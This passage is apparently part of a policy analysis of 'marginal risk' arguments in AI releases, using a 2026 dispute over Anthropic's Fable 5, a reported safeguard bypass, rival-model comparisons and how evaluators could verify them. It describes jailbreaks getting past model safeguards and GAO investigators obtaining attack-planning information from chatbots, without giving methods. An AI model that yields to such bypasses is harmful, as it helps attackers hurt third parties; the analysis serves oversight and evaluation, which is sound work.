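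Such a split could help decide who pays for monitoring or safeguards, but it doesn't predict how much harm a withdrawal would prevent. In the example with two equal models, each developer has a share of $45 million but would still prevent no harm by withdrawing alone. The shares also shrink as competitors arrive. With nine equal models, each share would be $10 million, so a limit on each company's share would become easier to meet while the total harm stayed the same.

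A marginal figure also omits how B's release makes the existing harm more difficult to stop. When A was the only model, its developer or a government could prevent $90 million of harm a year by withdrawing it. B's release adds no harm, but withdrawing A would no longer be enough. Two companies, perhaps in different countries, would have to withdraw their models, and if B has open weights, copies that people have already downloaded can't be recalled.

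The same thing can happen with disasters that any one model could cause. When the risks are small, the total is close to their sum, as the earlier calculation for loss of control showed. But if five developers each have an independent 60% chance of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 99%, and one developer's withdrawal lowers it by only 1.5 percentage points. A developer's marginal risk can therefore look modest because the industry as a whole is so dangerous. And if all the models share a hidden flaw, so that either all fail or none does, one withdrawal may change nothing.

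### Counting models that rivals haven't released

Developers can create this situation by forecasting each other's releases. Suppose neither A nor B is out yet, and each developer expects the other to release its model within months. Each includes the other's expected model in its baseline, finds that its own model adds almost nothing, and releases it, so both forecasts come true. If each had counted only the models already available, it would have found that its own would add $90 million.

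Koessler and colleagues raise this danger when they say it is unclear whether risk estimates should count competitors' expected systems, because each company might then behave recklessly partly on the grounds that the others will. They still usually prefer to measure marginal risk, the increase in risk, for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. But they want a clear definition of the baseline, including whether it contains a company's own current models, since one company could then climb all 15 steps by itself.

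They also list a competitor's likely release among the strategic considerations that a company will weigh alongside its risk estimate. Keeping the two separate seems sensible, because a forecast about a rival can be a legitimate reason for a decision but looks like a measurement when it is included in the risk estimate.

*eas forgot what marginal means*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains more generally about people who call a future inevitable and then make "marginal" decisions on that basis. The post objects to presenting speculation as marginal thinking, not to speculation itself.

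Whether two developers can both hold back depends partly on what they stand to lose. Suppose a company earns $30 million if only it releases its model, or $15 million if both companies release theirs. If either model is released, each company also loses money from the resulting harm, through lawsuits, new regulation and lost trust.

| Cost of the harm to each company | It releases, rival doesn't | Rival releases, it doesn't | Both release | Neither releases |
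| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | +$10 million | −$20 million | −$5 million | 0 |
| $50 million | −$20 million | −$50 million | −$35 million | 0 |

When the cost is $20 million, a company does better by releasing whatever its rival does, even though both end up worse off than if neither had released. They probably need a rule that somebody enforces. When the cost is $50 million, a company does better by holding back if it trusts its rival to do the same, so a promise that both can check may be enough. (Below $15 million, both companies profit from releasing and only the public loses.)

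That trust is fragile. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough to avert a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger point was, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and governments would record in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios.

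A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones is already a public, conditional plan of this sort. Mengesha objects that it relaxes commitments instead of improving protection. Companies could instead file conditional promises to strengthen their safeguards, for example to add a costly one as soon as two competitors agree to do the same.

### When holding back alone achieves nothing

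The defence can still be right for a single developer deciding today. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make one attempt, with a 10% chance of success if a model helps them and 1% otherwise. Half use a careful developer's model, whose safeguards deny help to 80% of them, and half use a careless rival's, whose safeguards deny help to 20%. The expected number of successes is 14 in the first group and 41 in the second, for a total of 55.

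Now the careful developer withdraws its model. If all the attackers who used it give up on AI, they have 5 successes and the total falls to 46. If they all move to the rival, they have 41 and the total rises to 82. Withdrawing the model does more harm than good if more than a quarter of them move to the rival. Safeguards that annoy people into leaving could have the same effect.

This is a good argument for keeping the careful model on the market, but not for weakening its safeguards. If the careful developer matched its rival and stopped only 20%, the total would be 82, the same as the worst result of withdrawing.

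A developer that wants to rely on the argument needs evidence about people as well as models. Matching a rival's weaker safeguards would leave misuse risk unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable, although they think switching is probably easy in most cases, and they consider the third unlikely. The best evidence would come from the pooled company records and the two-model trial arm described earlier.

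The developer also has to consider whether its rivals would respond. In the two-model example, withdrawing A prevents nothing if B stays available. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that B's developer also withdraws B in response, the expected benefit is $9 million a year. Competitors' past behaviour, such as whether they copied the company's earlier safeguards, is some evidence of how they would respond. A careful company also doesn't necessarily lose business. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, though they don't estimate how much this is worth.

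A developer that discounts a model's harms because a rival's model can do the same should discount its benefits by the same amount. If GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws as Fable 5, defenders can also use GPT-5.5, so they lost little on those tasks when Fable 5 was suspended. Defenders may still find it harder than criminals to switch models, because a company may have built its contracts and software around one. The case for release is strongest when a model gives defenders something new and attackers nothing new, and a rival's equal performance on the same task supports only the claim that attackers gain nothing new.

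### Someone else would do it anyway

A developer can be right that its model added no harm and still bear some responsibility for what people did with it. The argument that it doesn't goes roughly like this:

1. An act is wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. If the developer hadn't released the model, attackers would have used a rival's and done the same damage.
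3. So releasing the model wasn't wrong.

The second premise is a factual claim, and it is false if some attackers would otherwise have given up, taken longer or been caught. Even where the second is true, the first premise is doubtful. Suppose a thief takes an unlocked bicycle that another thief would have taken five minutes later. The owner would have lost the bicycle anyway, but the first thief still stole it and has to give it back.

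The argument also excuses too many people. If both developers in the two-model example use it, it implies that neither has done anything wrong, although together they caused $90 million of harm a year. Someone who accepts the first premise can reply that the two companies acted wrongly as a group. That seems right, but then each company must have some obligation as a member of the group, such as a duty to propose a joint withdrawal or to support a law that binds both.

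Developers can fairly object that they are less like thieves than like a hardware shop that sells crowbars, because they sell a general tool that a few customers misuse. Most people wouldn't blame the shop for a burglary, but that is because crowbars have ordinary uses and the shop can't tell which customer is a burglar, not because another shop sells them too. If a customer says which house he plans to break into, the shop can't excuse the sale by pointing out that he could have bought a crowbar elsewhere. An AI developer's responsibility likewise depends on what it could have known about the request and what precautions it took.

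Replaceability matters more when someone is choosing what to do next. A government with limited staff should restrict the models where doing so would prevent the most harm, and it may reasonably leave a replaceable one alone. The replaceable model's developer can still be to blame if an attack happens.

Some developers offer a different defence, that a careful company at the frontier makes a good outcome more likely. This defence claims a benefit rather than just little added harm, so evidence that other companies would build the same thing doesn't establish it.

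### Two sufficient causes in law

A version of the two-model problem arises in tort law, the law on when one person must compensate another for harm. Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Both people would escape liability under a strict but-for test, like the mine owners in Williams and colleagues' asbestos example. Some legal systems drop the test in such cases.

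An attacker who used only Fable 5 while GPT-5.5 was available doesn't fit the pattern of two fires that both reach a house. Only Fable 5 contributed to the attack, so GPT-5.5's developer is like a bystander holding an unlit match. The bystander's presence doesn't seem to excuse the person who started the fire. A court would also consider the attacker's own responsibility, whether Fable 5's developer owed the victim a duty of care, and whether its precautions were reasonable.

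Koessler and colleagues suggest using the but-for test in risk thresholds, so that a company counts a harm towards its threshold only if the harm wouldn't have happened without its model. With two equal models, neither company would count any of the $90 million, and both could stay below a strict threshold. Regulators could avoid this by asking whether the harm would have happened without any of the models of similar ability.

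### Comparing the remedies

Five remedies would handle the two examples differently.

| Remedy | Fifteen releases | Two sufficient models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 5% limit over a fixed-date baseline | No single model may take the harm above $105 million | Each developer finds an increase of $90 million, and neither may release |
| An absolute ceiling on total harm, here $150 million in the first example and $50 million in the second | The ninth release breaks the ceiling | Neither model may come out |
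| Reporting both figures | The 15th developer reports 5% over the best rival and 108% over the starting point | Each reports $0 over the rival and $90 million over no AI |
| An industry-wide total | The total shows $208 million | The total shows a joint increase of $90 million |
| The European rail rule | Harm stays at $100 million | Once one model is out, the other may follow |

Reporting both figures, one with existing AI in the baseline and one without, is the easiest of these. It prevents no harm by itself, but it would make the build-up visible. Even if developers published only the increase over the previous best model, outsiders could multiply those figures to estimate the total, though the errors would accumulate too. If each figure had an independent error of about 5%, the error in the total after 15 releases would be about 20%.

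A fixed-date baseline limits releases, but a company that adopts one alone may prevent little. It also doesn't account for attackers combining models, so two models that each stay within the 5% could exceed it when used together.

The rail rule, GAMAB, allows no release to increase harm, so small increases can't accumulate. It would also require a more capable model to have better safeguards than its predecessor, because without them it would be more dangerous. But the result depends on when the rule starts. If it starts before either A or B exists, the first model fails, because it would raise the harm from $10 million to $100 million. If it starts afterwards, $100 million becomes the accepted baseline.

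Ziosi and colleagues explain a related rule, "globally at least equivalent", which allows a new risk if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere. A developer whose model enabled attacks causing $20 million in damage could offset them by fixing flaws that would have caused as much. This might work within cybersecurity, but it would be much harder to decide how many fixed flaws make up for a slightly higher chance of a biological attack.

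Industry-wide totals deal most directly with both examples, provided that they are measured on a fixed scale. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes sector-wide oversight modelled on bank regulation. One of its measures combines the computing power used to train a model with scores for the model's autonomy and reach. The scores run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the sector. The scale therefore moves with the frontier, which the author regards as an advantage but which is a drawback for tracking total harm. A model with half the leader's reach scores 0.5, and if the leader's reach doubles, the same model scores 0.25 although it is as dangerous as before. A regulator could correct this by also publishing the scores on a scale fixed at some past date.

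An absolute ceiling also has to cover the whole industry. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour, so twice as many flights can mean twice as many crashes even if every airline complies. A ceiling per model would have the same weakness. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar problem in rocket launches, where American regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI regulator could likewise set one limit for all models together, but it would have to decide which companies get to use it up.

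It would also need credible estimates of the total harm, which Koessler and colleagues consider too unreliable to be the sole basis for release decisions. Companies would have a reason to keep the estimates low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the 12 companies it reviewed had demonstrated that its thresholds and safeguards kept the remaining risk within a stated tolerance. It also criticised OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitor clauses for tying standards to industry practice instead of an absolute level of risk.

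Some industries set two limits on risk, and this may be the best way to give rival models their proper weight. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. If AI had such limits for the industry as a whole, a developer could not use a rival model to excuse risk above the upper limit. Below it, the developer could argue that a costly safeguard isn't worth having because attackers would use a rival model instead, but it would have to produce evidence that they would.

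## Why outsiders can rarely check the claim

Evidence about a rival's model will persuade only people who can check it or who trust someone who has. A reader needs eight things to repeat a developer's test, and Anthropic's two main statements in June 2026 supply few of them.

| What a reader needs | Anthropic, 12 June | Anthropic, 30 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task | Outline only: read a certain codebase and fix its flaws | Outline only: find the flaws in Amazon's report and exploit one |
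| The prompts | No | No |
| Model versions and test dates | Names GPT-5.5 but no other model, no dates | Names eight models, no dates |
| Safeguard settings | Other models found the minor flaws without a bypass | No |
| Tools and budget | No | No |
| Number of runs | No | No |
| Failures | No | "Many" models found the flaws, with no word on which failed, if any did |
| Scoring | No | No |

On 12 June Anthropic promised more details within 24 hours. Its 30 June post added the models' names but not the test conditions, and its later post on Fable 5's safeguards doesn't mention the comparison.

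Of the missing items, the number of runs and the safeguard settings would probably help a reader most, because they show how reliably a rival's model does the task and whether it needs a jailbreak. The budget is unlikely to have determined the result on tasks this easy. The scoring also matters, because "the same demonstration" could mean code that does everything Fable 5's code did, or code that only triggers the same flaw.

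Whether a competitor's model was a real alternative depends partly on when it was released. According to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a commentary on the affair, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code within a day of the government's order. If Anthropic tested that version, an attacker could not have used it instead of Fable 5 when Fable 5 was first on sale, though it had become a real alternative by the time Fable 5 returned.

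### No public confirmation

According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong. That judgement is about how hard the safeguards are to get past, so it isn't evidence of whether GPT-5.5 can do the tasks in Amazon's report.

CAISI may know more than it has published. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. A 30 June letter to two White House officials, released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), raised reports of this ban. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 the same day. If CAISI did compare Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, it has not published the result.

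Amazon hasn't publicly confirmed or disputed the comparison either. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a statement from its cloud business, AWS, welcomed Fable 5's return. iClarified (2026) relays a report that security researchers tested Amazon's findings before the government acted, but gives no results. Somebody may therefore have repeated part of the work, but there seems to be no published replication of the comparison with rival models.

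The closest independent evidence comes from AISI. On its hardest set of short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. A model that does this well on hard tasks could very plausibly manage the easy ones in Amazon's report. But AISI tested an earlier Mythos model on different tasks, so its figures make Anthropic's claim more believable without confirming it.

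### What stops people from repeating the test

Publishing the task can help attackers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, faced this problem when it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Its investigators got past all four chatbots' safeguards and obtained information for planning attacks with explosives or attacks on the electricity grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, withholds the prompts and doesn't identify which chatbot gave which answers.

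That put Anthropic in the outsider's position. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes Anthropic's letter asking GAO for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots had given any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside its scope. Anthropic's requests were reasonable, and much like those a reader of its June posts would make.

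GAO had a stronger reason for secrecy than Anthropic did. As Moussouris wrote, Amazon's test code contained both known and planted flaws, and publishing planted flaws endangers nobody. The bypass needed to stay secret at least until Anthropic had blocked it, but by Anthropic's account the other models had found the minor flaws without a bypass. With Amazon's permission, Anthropic could probably have released the code and the plain requests it gave those models while keeping the bypass secret.

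Even testers who have the task must get the models to attempt it. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until the company can better restrict access to people it knows are legitimate. When a rival's model refuses, the tester can't tell whether it could have done the task. A jailbreak might show whether it could, but using one can break the rival's terms of use and lead to the tester losing the account. After GAO's tests, one company suspended an investigator's account and two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO couldn't determine whether those removals were safety measures or errors.

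Government testers can avoid the refusals because developers often lend them models with reduced or removed safeguards. One company said it had given the British government test models without any guardrails, CyberScoop reported. The public can't get these versions. Mythos 5, which would show what Fable 5's underlying model can do, is also restricted to approved organisations.

Companies also change the models on their servers, and can retire them altogether. Since Fable 5 came back with its new classifier, an outsider who learned Amazon's technique could hardly ever reproduce what the researchers saw. GAO had a milder form of this problem. By the time its report came out, Google had pointed out that the tests involved earlier models, and OpenAI had replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said Astra generally refused more often, but GAO didn't independently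 verify this in its report.

Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone who saved a copy can run exactly the same model years later. An outsider with a copy of Kimi K2.7, the code and the prompts could check the part of Anthropic's claim about that model.

### Which model gave the answer

Independent testers had trouble measuring Fable 5 even before the government intervened. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, attributes the trouble to the model's safeguards. Classifiers screened prompts for biology, chemistry, AI engineering and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged prompts went to Opus 4.8. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so a tester who didn't check it could credit Fable 5 with an answer from Opus 4.8.

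Testers who connected through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal instead. They could send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count the refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when the testing company Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions, but scored 55.56% and came 94th with refusals counted as failures.

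A third option is to leave out the flagged tasks. Suppose the model behind Fable 5 can solve 80% of a set of tasks, Opus 4.8 can solve 50%, and the classifiers flag half of the set regardless of difficulty. The tester could report any of these scores:

| How the tester treats flagged tasks (invented figures) | Score for "Fable 5" |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 answers them | 65% |
| They count as failures | 40% |
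| The tester leaves them out | 80% |

If GPT-5.5 solves 60%, Fable 5 is slightly better, much worse or much better, depending on a choice that many readers will never notice.

Real results show a smaller version of the same effect. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. When Opus 4.8 took over at some point, the pass rate was 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. (The testers also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. If all of those had gone to Opus 4.8, the combined rate should have been about 21%, so they must have counted some tasks differently.)

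None of the three options works for a dispute about hacking. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A tester who lets Opus 4.8 answer them is measuring Opus 4.8, one who counts refusals as failures gets a score near zero, and one who leaves out the flagged questions has almost none left. In June, Anthropic named Opus 4.8 as one of the models that could match Fable 5, so an outsider who overlooked the switch might compare Opus 4.8 with itself and conclude that Anthropic was right.

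A jailbreak matters because it may let somebody use Fable 5 without its classifiers, so in June the model's score without them was one of the figures people most needed. The Batch argues that testing the model this way wouldn't settle the matter, since the public can't reach that version. That is a fair objection for a customer deciding what to buy.

Anthropic's 30-day data retention, meant to catch misuse, also prevented an independent test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

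### Exceptional at launch, ordinary after an incident

A developer benefits from calling its model exceptional when selling it, but ordinary after someone misuses it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had repeatedly described the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models as superhuman and too dangerous for the general public. When Fable 5 came out, AWS (2026) advertised it as making "Mythos-level capabilities available to all customers" and as having strong safeguards. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 provided "no such unique offensive capabilities".

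These statements can all be true if Fable 5's safeguards block the shared model's hacking skills but not its other skills. AWS was mostly promoting uses in office work and programming, where the classifiers interfere less.

Trying Amazon's bypass on harder tasks, as suggested earlier, would show only whether the bypass was narrow. To test Anthropic's other statements, an evaluator would give the same tasks to Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and the public version of Fable 5. If Mythos 5 did not clearly beat GPT-5.5 on the hard tasks, that would mean Anthropic exaggerated at launch, and a public Fable 5 that did better than GPT-5.5 on them would mean the safeguards fail to block some of what they are meant to block.

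Evidence for the claim about Mythos tends to come from sources that outsiders can't inspect. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* relies on an anonymous official's account of a test with intelligence agencies. It may well be accurate, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would have found the same vulnerabilities.

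Everyone else in the dispute also had interests, and Amazon's conflicted. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and, according to the Miami Herald, had secured a $100 billion spending commitment for its cloud service. The newspaper also says Anthropic was expected to go public later in 2026. Amazon therefore stood to lose if Fable 5 failed. But it also sells competing models, as AI Central points out, and the order covered none of them. It is unclear whether the company started the tests on its own initiative, because Fortune (2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

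OpenAI had little reason to say whether GPT-5.5 could do the same. Confirming it would have invited restrictions on the model, and denying it would have made the model look weaker to defenders. Chinese developers gained from the ban itself. Shares in Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, closed 33% higher on the following Monday.

Security firms want access to strong models for their own work, and some sell systems that run on cheap ones, so they benefit if people believe cheap models are good enough. The government needed to justify its order. The Next Web (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

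These interests don't mean that anyone was wrong, but they affect how much weight a statement deserves when no evidence accompanies it. Such a statement deserves more weight if it goes against the speaker's interest. If OpenAI had confirmed that GPT-5.5 wrote the same exploit, that would have been better evidence than Anthropic's word. Anthropic's admission that its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit also went mildly against the company's interest, because Anthropic sells Haiku 4.5 with lighter safeguards than Fable 5's.

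### Who could check it

Government institutes are best placed to check the claim because several companies give them access to their models. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators could handle a dangerous task without publishing it.

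NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is an example of such a comparison. UK AISI and CAISI measured how well Kimi K3 and other models could write exploits for known flaws, a task similar to the exploit task in Amazon's report. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder reports that the American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

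An average of 76% could come from three models that scored 95%, 90% and 43%, so it can't settle a claim about one named American model. The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the scores don't show what a member of the public would get.

The assessment came out in July, after the reported ban on publishing, so the ban apparently wasn't total. It was still in effect in some form in November, when Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent head and had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised a framework for testing new models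 in August but had not released it. Britain's AISI has about eight times the American centre's budget and publishes more, but it has no direct regulatory powers and depends on companies for access.

Private auditors can see confidential material under contract. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists outside testers that examined one developer's models, including SecureBio for biology and Pattern Labs for hacking. They could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. Redacting a working exploit makes sense, but a company might use the same right to remove an embarrassing number. A contract could let the company cut prompts but not results. The Associated Press notes that companies can also limit an auditor's access or stop using the auditor. Moussouris's reading of Amazon's report was an informal audit of this kind, and its weakness was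 that Anthropic chose the reader.

An auditor doesn't always need a company's permission to test its models. Gray Swan, a start-up, publishes a tracker that compares models from many developers on 17 measures, including resistance to attacks hidden in documents or web pages. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the conclusions. It has also developed 12 further tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Those models did badly on several of the published measures, which is mildly reassuring about the tracker's independence.

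Keeping test questions private protects the public and the test, but readers then have to trust the people who hold the questions. In 2026 the data company Scale AI built DualChem with CAISI, the American centre, and ran it on about 30 models. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. A general set like this also won't contain the task in dispute. Sending questions to a company's servers exposes them, so ARC Prize refused to do it. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has worked since March 2026 with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential.

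A developer could keep a disputed task secret but publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anybody alters the file. Once the flaws are patched, it would release the file, and readers could confirm that it hadn't swapped in an easier task. A matching hash wouldn't prove that the developer had reported all its runs.

Competitors can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025, each relaxing its models' external safeguards for the other. VentureBeat reports that the tests covered only public models, that Anthropic left out o3-pro because of a compatibility problem, and that the aim was to find the most concerning things the models might try to do. That is different from measuring whether a model can write an exploit. The same arrangement could have worked in June, with OpenAI running Amazon's tasks on GPT-5.5 and publishing the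 result. But it requires the rival's consent, and OpenAI had reasons to refuse.

For a case like Fable 5, a government institute free to publish would be the best choice, because it could hold Amazon's report and test both models with and without safeguards. If none is available, an auditor with a guaranteed right to publish results would be a good substitute.

### A claim that others could check

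Easy tasks don't need hundreds of runs. If both models succeed about 95% of the time, around 60 runs each are enough to test a 10-point margin. Anthropic could have published something like this in June (all the results and test details are invented):

> GPT-5.5 helps an attacker write an exploit for the third flaw in Amazon's report about as well as Fable 5 does after the reported bypass. From 15 to 17 June 2026, we ran each model 60 times. We used the 9 June release of Fable 5 with the bypass, and the public version of GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards and no bypass. Both got the same code, the same request apart from the bypass wording, a terminal and a test server, with limits of one hour and $10 per run. A run succeeded if a script confirmed that the exploit had crashed the server. Fable 5 succeeded 58 times and GPT-5.5 57 times. Two of GPT-5.5's three failures were refusals. We had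 set a margin of 10 points in advance, and the upper end of the 90% interval for Fable 5's advantage was about 9 points. We have published the code, the request and all the transcripts, with the bypass removed. A government institute that has the bypass repeated 20 runs per model. Fable 5 succeeded 19 times and GPT-5.5 all 20 times. We have not tested harder flaws.
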